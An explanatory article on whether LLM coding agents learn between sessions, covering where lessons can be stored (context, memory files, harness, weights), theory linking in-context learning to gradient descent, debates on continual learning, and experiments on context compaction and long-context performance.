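# Do LLM coding agents learn between sessions, or only accumulate information in context and files?

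## What a coding agent is and where its experience can be stored

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. A person sets the task and sometimes steps in, while the agent reads the project's files, runs commands, edits code and checks the results. Over a year, a developer may give an agent hundreds of jobs in the same codebase, and on many of them the agent discovers details such as where a setting is defined or which test fails at random. Unlike a human colleague, the language model inside the agent normally won't know these details on the next job, because it stays fixed while people use it.

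A coding agent may keep nothing from a working session, or it may keep something in a file, in the surrounding software or in the model itself. Keeping something does not guarantee that later work improves, since an agent can accumulate thousands of notes and solve no more tasks than before.

### The model and its two sources of knowledge

Language models process text as tokens, short pieces that average about 3.5 English characters for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each possible next token. The software that runs the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation.

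The model's weights and its context determine those probabilities. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets. Kimi K2.5, the model on which the company Cursor built its own coding model, has 1.04 trillion of them, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The context is the text that the model takes as input.

The context has a hard limit, called the context window. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) defines it as the largest number of tokens the model can use in one call, including both input and output. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists windows of one million tokens for its current models, which is roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Even a window this large can fill up, because an agent may run hundreds of commands on a single request, and the output of each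 one takes up room.

Any information the model can use at a given moment is in its weights or its context. A note on disk has no effect on the model until a program copies the text into the context.

### The agent loop

That program is the harness, the software around the model. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. The recurring parts of their harnesses are a control loop, tool definitions, a way to track state, and a strategy for managing the context. The number of tools ranged from 0 to 37, but every agent that lets the model choose its own steps also lets it read, search, edit and execute code.

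Suppose a user types "fix the failing tests", the example request in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions, some details about the working folder and the user's request. The model can only produce text, and some of that text takes the form of a tool call, here to run the test suite. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The context now contains an error message that names a file, so the model produces a call to search for that file. Over the next turns, it produces calls to read the file, edit it and run the tests again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user with no tool call.

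The model keeps nothing between these calls. Bolin explains that Codex sends the whole conversation again with every request, which keeps each request stateless. The servers can reuse earlier computation when the beginning of a prompt has not changed, which saves money and time but adds no information. So when an agent at its sixth step uses an error it met at its second, it can do so because the error message is still in the context. Researchers call this in-context learning, because text in the context changes the model's behaviour while the weights stay the same. There is some theoretical dispute about whether it counts as learning.

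### How training makes the weights, and when it stops

Developers train a coding model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights a little after each batch to improve the predictions. Developers then train the model further on code. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe from the chip company NVIDIA in which this middle stage used up to 500 billion tokens. About 41% of them came from proposed code changes and the problem reports linked to them, 20% from whole repositories (a project's files and their history), 10% from recordings of agents at work, and another 20% from repeated pretraining data. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate worked examples of the behaviour they want.

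The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and is updated based on the results. Cursor selects a coding problem, has the model attempt it several times in a copy of the harness that customers use, and updates the weights based on how good the solutions are. The coding stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe for an open model, measures quality with a reward of 1 if all the tests pass at the end and 0 if any test fails. The algorithm compares attempts at the same problem and makes the steps of the better ones more likely. The recipe drops problems on which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, because all the attempts get the same reward.

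During this stage, experience with running software does change the model. This stage ends before release, and customers run a saved version of the weights, called a checkpoint. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which offline training on data produces a checkpoint whose weights stay fixed after deployment. Anthropic states in *Model IDs and versioning* that it does not update the weights behind an existing model name and that an improved version gets a new name.

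Users can still see a model's behaviour shift from one week to the next for reasons other than learning. Anthropic says that the software that serves a model, such as its safety classifiers and the code that picks tokens, may change and produce small differences. Some shorter names for older Claude models also point to whichever dated version is most recent.

### What a session leaves behind

A session is one continuous run of an agent. It begins with a fresh context and ends when the harness discards that context, including the user's explanations, error messages and failed attempts that the model had read. The edited files stay on the disk, and often a transcript does too. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a log on the user's machine, and the user can resume an old session from that log. A new session, however, starts without the conversation history of earlier ones,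 according to Anthropic. The log has no effect on a model until a person or a program feeds some of it back.

Long sessions reach the limit of the context window before they end, and harnesses handle this by compaction. When the conversation approaches the limit, the harness has the model summarize it, replaces the conversation with the summary, and continues. Rombaut counted seven distinct compaction strategies among the 13 agents. The summary leaves out some information. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file. Compaction lets a single session run longer but does not by itself carry anything into the next one.

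Memory files are notes, rules and written procedures ("skills") stored outside the model. The harness copies some or all of them into the context of later sessions. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday and the model writes it down. On Thursday, the note is in the context of a new conversation before the user's first message. People write some memory files and agents write others. Not every note reaches the model. Claude Code starts each session with only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main file in which the agent keeps its own notes, so a lesson on line 300 has no effect unless the model looks for it.

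### A notation for the stores

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of 108 methods for making agents improve with use, offer a compact way of saying where a lesson has gone. They write an agent as

Aₜ = (Sₜ, Hₜ, θₜ)

S stands for assets, which are memory, skills, tools and the persistent material from which the harness builds contexts. H is the architecture, which includes the harness, the order of the stages of work and any division of labour among several agents. θ stands for the model's weights. The subscript t counts rounds of updating, not tasks. When the agent works on a task, it produces software, a record of its actions and feedback such as test results. An update mechanism may use the record and feedback to propose a new version of S, H or θ, which then either replaces the old version or is discarded.

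Zhou and colleagues define the text that the model reads at a given moment separately from this triple. They call it c(x), the context assembled for situation x, and cap its length at the model's token limit. An unchanged agent will have different contexts for two different tasks, so it makes sense to treat the context as a fourth, temporary store.

The boundary between S and H is partly a convention. The survey classifies tools as assets, whereas engineers usually count them as part of the harness. θ is clearly separate from both. Of the 108 methods, 51 mainly change assets, 43 the architecture and only 14 the weights. These counts don't measure which approach works best.

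### One fact in four places

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a Python project that includes a package written in C. It runs the tests, and they all fail with a message that a module is missing. The agent searches the project, finds a build script and runs it. The script compiles the C package, and the tests now run, so the lesson is to compile the package before running the tests.

| Where the lesson goes | Who can use it next | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
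|---|---|---|---|
| Context, c(x) | The same session | Until the session ends or a summary omits it | Start a new session |
| Memory file, in S | Any later session whose harness loads the file | Until someone edits the file | Delete the line |
| Check in the harness, in H | Every session that runs through that harness | Until someone changes the code | Remove the check |
| Weights, θ | Everyone who uses the new checkpoint, in any repository | As long as that checkpoint stays in service | Go back to an older checkpoint, or train again |

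The harness automatically appends the error and the build output to the context, so the lesson gets there without anyone deciding to store it. The compiled package stays on the disk, so in a second session on the same machine the tests run and the agent doesn't need the lesson. In a second session that starts from a clean copy of the repository, the module is missing again. Someone who watched only the first machine could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent had remembered the lesson.

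The agent or the developer can add a line to the memory file, such as "Compile the C package before running the tests." If the developer commits the file to the repository, colleagues' agents and different models can read it too. The line takes up a little of the context in every session that loads it, including sessions that don't involve the tests. It is only advice, so the model may read it and still run the tests without compiling the package first. If the project later drops the C package, the line stays in the file until somebody notices it.

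A check in the harness runs without the model having to read anything. A few lines of code intercept the test command and build the package if the compiled version is missing or older than its source. If the developer switched to another model, the tests would still run, though the new model would have no information about why. Because the check runs regardless of what the model does, a faulty one that rebuilds the package every time will slow down every session.

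The agent cannot write to its own weights in ordinary use. For the lesson to get there, the model's developer would have to obtain the session, or make up tasks like it, and then train and release a new checkpoint. For example, the developer might collect many repositories whose tests fail until something compiles. Attempts that build first would earn the reward, so training would make building first more likely. The model would probably learn a general habit, such as "when a module is missing, look for a build step", more than a fact about one project. It would then apply that habit in every other repository, including some where it wastes time. Current models presumably have much of this habit already. Singhal and colleagues included build logs in their training mix because agents constantly read such output. The change is hard to undo because there is no line to delete, and going back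 to the older checkpoint also gives up whatever else the new one gained. Zhou and colleagues make the general point that deeper changes can influence more decisions and are harder to trace or reverse.

The agent could also store the lesson outside itself, by editing the project so that the test command compiles the package automatically. Every later agent and human developer would then avoid the failure. Under Zhou and colleagues' definition, this changes the software under repair and not the agent, because S, H and θ are unchanged. Later sessions would still go better, so a rising success rate in one repository is not enough to show that the agent working there has changed.

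## Theory: what reading a context changes and what training changes

A coding agent may act more sensibly after it reads an error message, and a model may do the same after its developer trains it on thousands of such errors. Some researchers have found close mathematical parallels between the two processes. Others hold that only training counts as learning.

### A gradient step and a forward pass

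Developers train a model by gradient descent. They choose a loss function L, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are on some examples. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training algorithm then moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The arrow means the new θ replaces the old one, so every later input goes through the new weights.

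Suppose a toy model has one weight, w = 2, that multiplies its input. The developer wants the output 6 for the input 1, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(w × 1 − 6)². At w = 2 the gradient is 2 − 6 = −4, so a step with learning rate η = 1 gives w = 2 + 4 = 6. Until someone trains it again, the model will output 6 for the input 1 and also 12 for the input 2, whether or not the developer wanted the second result.

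A forward pass computes the probabilities of the next token from the model's input. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The pass uses the weights θ but doesn't change them. Servers reuse earlier computation by storing such activations in the KV cache (short for "keys and values").

Any resemblance between reading a context and training therefore has to lie in the activations.

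### One attention layer as one step of training

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, earlier tokens affect the current one through attention. Each earlier token supplies two vectors, a key and a value, and the current token supplies a query. The attention layer scores each key by its dot product with the query. Normally, a function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) left out the softmax and proved that a single layer of this "linear attention" can do the same thing as one step of gradient descent.

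In their setting, the context contains N worked examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct output yᵢ, followed by a new input x. The conventional way to predict the output for x is to fit a linear model y = Wx to the examples. The loss is the average of ½‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖², and one gradient step changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, this reduces to (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ, and the prediction for the new input is

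ΔW x = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢᵀx)

The right-hand side is also a formula for linear attention, with the xᵢ as keys, the yᵢ as values and x as the query.

Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), which follow the rule y = 3x, and η is 0.4. The gradient step gives a weight of 0.2 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 3, so the prediction for the input 4 is 12. The attention layer multiplies the keys 1 and 2 by the query 4 to get scores of 4 and 8, then computes the same prediction as 0.2 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) = 12, without computing or storing the weight 3.

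Training might never produce a layer that does this, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained one. They gave a single linear attention layer randomly generated regression problems. Each problem had a new rule, and most had ten examples of ten numbers each. The trained layer's errors matched those of one gradient step, even on inputs of a different scale from the training data. Models with more layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the shape of the loss.

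Two kinds of change happen here at different speeds. Ordinary training slowly sets the weights of the attention layer, and also sets a good learning rate for the fast process, which then fits each new problem in the activations. However, the models were small and were trained only on regression problems, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

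### Any context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, dropped the restriction to linear attention. They considered a standard building block of a transformer, an attention layer followed by a small neural network whose first operation is to multiply by a weight matrix W. Let A(x) be the output of the attention layer for the token x alone, and A(C, x) its output when x follows the context C. With the context, the network computes W·A(C, x). Dherin and colleagues asked what change to W would give the same result without the context:

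(W + ΔW)A(x) = W·A(C, x)

Subtracting W·A(x) from both sides leaves ΔW·A(x) = W(A(C, x) − A(x)). The following matrix satisfies this:

ΔW = W(A(C, x) − A(x))A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying both sides by A(x) confirms the formula. On the right, A(x)ᵀA(x) is the squared length of A(x) and cancels the denominator, which leaves W(A(C, x) − A(x)), as required. The rest of the network receives the same numbers either way, so the block's output is the same. Many other matrices would also work, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries and has no effect on inputs at right angles to A(x).

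To apply the formula to single numbers, let W = 2, A(x) = 1 and A(C, x) = 3. Then ΔW = 2 × (3 − 1) × 1 / 1² = 4. The changed weight is 6, and 6 × 1 gives the same output as 2 × 3. The gradient step in the toy model above also moved a weight from 2 to 6 and produced the output 6, so for this one input the context had the same effect as that training step.

A permanent weight change that matches the context's effect on one token can give a different output for another. Suppose the attention layer's output for a second token is 2 without the context and 3 with it. Then ΔW = 2 × (3 − 2) × 2 / 2² = 1, so the equivalent weight is 3. With the context, the model outputs 2 × 3 = 6 for this token. If a developer had made the first change permanent, the model would output 6 × 2 = 12 without the context. When the context is removed, A(C, x) equals A(x), so ΔW is zero. The trained weight of 6 applies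 to every input, even after the example that produced it is removed.

Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the computer never carries it out. It multiplies by the old W throughout, and ΔW describes the result. The derivation requires a non-zero A(x) and a matrix multiplication straight after the attention layer. In its simple form, it covers one block without skip connections, which are paths that add a layer's input to its output. An extended version covers stacks of blocks with skip connections, but it also requires changing a vector that each block adds. They checked it on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

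Since ΔW differs from token to token, no single fixed change seems able to reproduce a context's effect exactly in a general transformer. Dherin and colleagues found an approximation for a one-block model by computing ΔW for up to 100 different queries with the same context and solving for the single matrix that fitted them best. The more queries they used, the better this "thought patch" worked on 100 held-out queries. So one can turn a context into a lasting weight change, at least in a toy model, but this takes a separate computation that ordinary reading does not include.

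### Objections to the analogy

As Dherin and colleagues point out, the identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights a network has before training. A random network gets a ΔW from every context it reads but cannot do any task, so the existence of an equivalent weight change is not evidence that the model has learned something useful. In 2024, Deutch and colleagues found a similar problem with experiments that measured how closely in-context learning resembles gradient descent. Untrained models, which show no in-context learning, got similarity scores comparable to those of trained models.

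Dherin and colleagues show that as a model reads a context token by token, the implicit changes to W can take the form of a series of gradient steps. They concede that any series of additions to W can take that form, given a suitably chosen loss. Their comparison with real training is better evidence that reading a context resembles training. They fine-tuned a regression transformer on the same examples that another copy read in its context. The errors of the two copies fell in similar ways, and the real and implicit weight changes pointed in similar directions. The resemblance is real, but the model was again built for linear regression.

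Shen, Mishra and Khashabi argued in 2024 that the resemblance between in-context learning and gradient descent does not hold in models trained on natural text. In their experiments, the order of the examples affected the two methods differently, and each method changed LLaMA-7B's outputs in a different way. Reynolds and McDonell suggested in 2021 that examples in a prompt often help a model locate a task it has already learned in training, in which case the model learns nothing new from them. Much of what a coding agent does fits this description, probably including searching for a build script when a module is missing.

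The theory therefore supports only the claims that a context can do for one input what a weight change would do, and that small transformers can learn to fit a new rule in their activations. Nobody has shown that large language models in general run gradient descent on their prompts. All sides agree that the effect ends when the text leaves the context.

### Four criteria for a change that counts

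If the effect of a context vanishes, an agent can save some text and load it again. Whether this counts as learning depends partly on the definition. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent in terms of its assets, architecture and weights, and a lesson can be stored in any of the three. They set four conditions for calling an agent "self-evolving". The table applies these conditions to the line "Compile the C package before running the tests" in a memory file.

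| Criterion | What it requires | When the line about compiling meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Update target | A part of the agent changes, and not only the software it is working on | The line goes into the agent's memory |
| Update source | The system produces the change from coding experience and feedback | The agent wrote the line after a failed run. A developer who typed it from general knowledge would not count |
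| Reuse | Later coding work actually uses the change | The harness loads the line, or the agent finds it |
| Improvement | Later work becomes more capable, reliable or efficient than that of the unchanged agent under comparable conditions | Sessions that start from a clean copy waste fewer steps. On a machine that still has the compiled package, the line may make no difference |

An agent does not pass this test just by storing information or using it. Zhou and colleagues describe a sequence of five steps in which the agent collects experience, updates a component, uses the update, behaves differently and gets better results. Any of these steps can fail. For instance, an agent may retrieve a note that recommends what it was about to do anyway, so its behavior doesn't change.

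The total variation distance between an agent's action probabilities before and after an update, such as a new note, measures how much its behaviour changed. Suppose that in a given situation an agent runs the tests first 80% of the time and compiles first 20% of the time. With the note, it runs the tests first 30% of the time and compiles first 70% of the time. The distance is 0.5, because half of the total probability moved from testing first to compiling first. A distance of zero means that the note did not change the agent's behaviour in that situation. A large distance does not mean that the note helped, since bad advice also changes behaviour.

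Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, gives a practical version of the last criterion. He proposes comparing an agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks, because an agent can complete 95% of its tasks without getting better at them. The difference in performance is the agent's gain. On this functional view, it doesn't matter where the change occurs. Wang (2026), in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*, likewise holds that an agent can get better at its job without a new model.

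Zhou and colleagues also accept reuse within a single task, for example when an agent builds a tool halfway through a job and then uses it. A stricter notion, durable learning, requires the change to outlast the session but still allows it to be stored anywhere.

Companies that sell agents use the word "learning" less consistently. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) introduces memory files as a way for its model Claude to learn from experience. A Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), reports that Anthropic defines agent memory as knowledge that Claude gains from experience, including interactions with users, assigned tasks and what it keeps between sessions. This definition separates memory from changes to the weights, in-context learning and compaction, but doesn't specify which of these processes is learning.

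Elsewhere Anthropic also uses "learn" for what happens in the context. Its workshop announcement *Agents that remember* (2026) begins, "Every time you close a session, your agent loses everything it learned." *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) calls agents "self-improving" when a scheduled process reviews their past sessions and edits their memories, without changing the weights. A customer who reads that an agent "learns" can't tell from the word alone whether the agent will keep anything after the session ends, or whether what it keeps will help.

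### Can notes replace practice?

The best-known argument against relying on notes comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thinks no pupil will learn the instrument this way, however good the notes become, because people learn a skill by practising it and adjusting. Yet users can teach a language model only by giving it written instructions.

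Patel, who had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast, noticed that models do improve during a session. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs of corrections, but what it had picked up about his preferences was lost when the session ended. He doubted that a summary could preserve this, except perhaps in software engineering, where so much of the work is already text. Even there, he found that Claude Code would undo an optimization they had worked hard on, because compacting the session had removed the reason for it.

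The saxophone analogy is weaker for coding agents than for podcast editing. Each new pupil has never played before, while each new coding session starts with what the model learned in training. A short note may be enough for an expert even if it would be useless to a beginner. The lost optimization is a real failure, but a better summary might have prevented it, so it is evidence against notes that omit important details more than against notes in general.

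Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, thinks that focusing on lost information misses the harder problem of acquiring new knowledge. He distinguishes information, which is keeping track of what is going on, from knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking about the world. His standard examples of "real" continual learning are the human brain and AlphaZero, a program that became an expert at board games by playing against itself. Both have rules for permanently changing their own weights and can build on what they have learned for a very long time. Byrnes argues that no set of notes could replace the twenty years of learning in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert.

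Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on data with all linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model would fail to answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and a forward pass has only a fixed number of layers to work through such a chain. A human student has the same difficulty on the first day, but her brain changes as she studies, so by the fourth week she can understand a sentence that was gibberish in the first. The model's weights stay the same each time it reads the books.

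A commenter on the post replied that the model can get around this limit by writing. It can write an explanation of what it has worked out, and the next forward pass can use that text from its earliest layers. The activations stored in the KV cache would then serve the same purpose as updated weights. He granted that current models are bad at this but thought reinforcement learning could improve them. Byrnes answered that such an explanation is just one more page of textbook, and that good textbooks already contain explanations of this kind, but nobody has run an experiment to settle the disagreement.

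The identity of Dherin and colleagues implies that every context acts like some change of weights for a given input. It doesn't settle whether every useful change of weights has a context with the same effect, which Byrnes denies. Citing von Oswald and colleagues, he accepts that a context can imitate a small number of training steps, but he doubts that it can imitate millions of steps that build on one another.

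How well a note works for a coding agent depends largely on how new the material is to the model. The note about compiling the C package uses only concepts that any coding model already has, so it can work even if Byrnes is right. A large private codebase with unusual abstractions is closer to his thought experiment, and he lists such codebases among the places where language models tend to fail. Experiments can directly test part of this by putting the same new facts into the context and into the weights.

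Byrnes doesn't object to people calling notes "continual learning" as long as they don't confuse them with the real kind. But he disagreed when a commenter suggested that an eight-hour software task involves some learning, such as finding one's way around a new codebase. A person who had read two billion lines of code, he said, could do the task by recombining what they knew. That person would still have to find out which setting the team had changed last week, though. An employer would ordinarily call that learning the job, and a coding agent loses that kind of knowledge between sessions.

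In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen (2026) defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. He considers the sharp boundary between a language model's context and its weights artificial. Animals also have several learning systems, but these overlap in time, with synaptic changes lasting anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime.

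Lampinen sees two possibilities. Letting a model write notes, retrieve them when needed and later train on them may be enough, in which case the main obstacles are the cost and difficulty of updating weights often. Or the boundary between learning in context and learning through training may have to be removed. He finds current models weakest at cumulative learning, which lets a mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts pick up the next one faster. A memory file of a hundred unconnected facts about a repository could pass Lorica's test without showing any cumulative learning.

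### Does missing continual learning hold AI back?

Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, because models that cannot build up context on the job cannot replace employees. He thought there was a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. He expected the economic effect to be enormous once that happened, because copies of one model working in different jobs could pool what they learned.

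A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay (2025) and put the date for even odds at the end of 2028. He expected AI systems to be doing much of AI research by then and to find the missing methods sooner. In his scenario, developers start with a cruder method, training the model on data from its work every week and eventually every day. His date and the essay's are both personal judgments, and they differ mostly because the two writers disagree about how much AI will speed up research.

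The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with Patel's rough timeline but disputed his diagnosis. Patel had written that reinforcement learning is nothing like the deliberate way his human editors improve. Greenblatt guessed that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and need far more attempts to learn from it, but he regarded these as differences of degree that were already shrinking.

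Greenblatt also doubted that learning was the main bottleneck for most tasks. He wrote in June 2025 that software engineering agents could not yet match a person who had three hours, usually because the agents were confused or bad at acting on their own. Less than a year later, the people arguing with Byrnes cited eight-hour software tasks as their example of what models can do. The weights of these models stayed fixed during use. At least over that period, coding agents became able to take on much longer jobs without solving continual learning, because developers kept releasing better checkpoints.

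By December 2025, developers were paying for practice environments in which models rehearse tasks such as using a web browser or building a spreadsheet. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that these rehearsals are pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not near if they won't. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use.

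The dilemma leaves out a possibility that Greenblatt had described in June. A developer can use a lot of computing power to teach a model something once, then run many copies of it. Slow, expensive learning may be good enough when the lesson is useful to everyone, such as how to use a popular tool. It helps much less with a fact that matters in only one repository, because no developer has a reason to build a practice environment for it. Lampinen adds that continual learning is not obviously necessary for any particular goal, since a model that learns a new field less efficiently than a mathematician may still have new insights in it. Byrnes, though sceptical about contexts and notes, also warns against concluding from his argument that language models cannot reach superintelligence.

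## Experiments on long, summarised and dropped context

Patel complained that Claude Code undid an optimization after compaction had removed the reason for it from the context. That is one person's experience, but researchers have since measured such losses in controlled experiments. Some experiments cut or summarize part of the context, while others keep all of it and test how well the model uses it.

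### How a context fills up

In *Context engineering*, a worked example from Anthropic, Isabella He (2026) recorded the size of an agent's context at every step. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to compare eight biology reviews of about 41,000 tokens each. Its context grew from 1,058 tokens at the start to 166,043 after four reviews and 332,821 after all eight. By the end, file contents made up 96% of the context and the user's request 0.1%. A coding agent's context fills in much the same way, with source files and test logs. This agent finished because its model had a million-token window. With a 200,000-token window, the server would have rejected its fourth call, stopping the task halfway.

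A harness can make room in several ways, and each of them discards something different.

| Method | What stays in the context | What goes | How the agent can get it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Usually the most recent text | Everything in the part that the harness cuts, including instructions | Only from a log or file, if there is one |
| Clearing old tool results | All messages, and a record that each tool call happened | The output of old calls, such as file contents | Make the call again |
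| Compaction | A summary, sometimes with the original request or the latest step | Exact wording, and whatever the summary omits | Reread the project's files, which may not contain it |
| Restart from notes | The notes that the harness loads | The whole conversation | Open other notes or the log |

Clearing old tool results is the mildest method. By default, Anthropic's version starts at 100,000 tokens and keeps the results of the last three tool calls. The agent can reread a file whose contents were cleared, but it can't recover the output of a test that failed only once.

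Most harnesses start compaction when the context reaches 90 to 95% of the window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). The harness then adds an instruction to the end of the conversation. In Codex, the instruction is to write a "handoff summary" for another model, covering progress and key decisions, constraints and user preferences, the remaining steps, and any critical data (reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents*, 2026). Before summarising, Claude Code tries measures that need less computation, such as shortening large tool outputs, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026).

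Harnesses differ in what they keep alongside the summary. *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents to work with compaction, uses a harness that keeps the original request and the agent's last action with its result. It deletes everything else, including the previous summary. In the harness that Salle and colleagues tested, the summary replaces the entire history, so the user's first instructions are kept only if the model includes them in the summary.

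Suppose a harness compacts 160,000 tokens of context into a 5,000-token summary. Most of what it removes is unneeded, but it may also drop a short instruction such as "Don't change the public interface". An instruction that is dropped once normally stays lost, because the model writes each new summary from a context that includes the previous summary but not the text it replaced. If the instruction has a 95% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

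### Text that is present but poorly used

An agent can also fail to use text that is still in its context. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that the models of the time used information at the beginning or end of a long input more reliably than information in the middle. In 2025 the company Chroma tested 18 newer models for its report *Context Rot* and found that performance declined as inputs grew, even when they contained the relevant information.

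The latest models can mostly recall a fact from a long input. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. On tasks that only required recall, scores were close to the maximum and fell relatively little as the input grew. Scores fell more when the model had to learn a pattern from the input or keep track of a changing state. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a similar split. Frontier models score close to the maximum on a standard recall test, but GPT-5.4's performance begins to degrade at around 40,000 tokens on a test that requires counting and combining many items.

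Results on very long inputs vary by model. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning about networks described in long texts, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at every length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points, but three Llama models lost more than 25 and one model lost nothing. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 still used information in the middle of the input less well, even with inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

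Length may not be the cause. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, used a test that hides short statements about people and objects in passages from books, and shortened each input to a quarter of its length in two ways. Cutting out the middle regardless of content lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.92 to 0.31, because the cut nearly always removed some of the statements. Removing only book text hardly changed its score (0.93 before, 0.95 after), but raised the scores of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0.20 to 0.28 and Sonnet 4.6 from 0.33 to 0.43. Irrelevant text therefore distracted the weaker models but did the strongest ones no measurable harm, at least in inputs of up to 32,000 tokens.

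*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) traced the distraction to attention. In five small open models, the share of attention that the relevant passage kept explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how badly the model did, while length explained 2 to 8%. Neutral filler barely harmed four of the models. The harm came from text that competed with the relevant passage. If this also holds for large models, coding agents are at risk, since their contexts often contain several versions of the same file. Arjmandi's selective cutting is also much harder in real work, where nobody has marked in advance which lines will matter.

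### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People rarely give an agent a complete specification at the start. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing a Python function or a database query, and split each into small pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Models that got all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions accounted for little of the drop.

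Most of these conversations were short, and two turns were enough to produce the effect, so a full context window can't explain it. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a complete solution too early and keep building on it even when new information contradicted it. Their best attempts were only 16% worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 65, well below the 93 it scored with the full instruction.

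Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with newer models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o. They then replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it answer the last message again. This raised scores by 0.223 on function-calling tasks but lowered them by 0.133 on coding tasks, presumably because the earlier replies contained useful code. In a smaller comparison, filler as long as the original replies had nearly the same overall effect as "Acknowledged", so the content of the replies mattered more than their length. Deleting all of an agent's history can therefore remove useful work along with mistakes.

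*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models have the necessary ability but misjudge what the user wants. Training can apparently correct much of this. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to behave in a conversation as they would if given the full instruction at once, which brought them to 92–100% of their single-turn performance. Because that improvement is in the weights, it carries over to later conversations.

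Changing requirements are another problem in long coding conversations. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, revised their code over eight turns. Depending on the model, the revisions broke some previously correct behaviour in 40 to 73% of tasks, and later turns rarely restored it.

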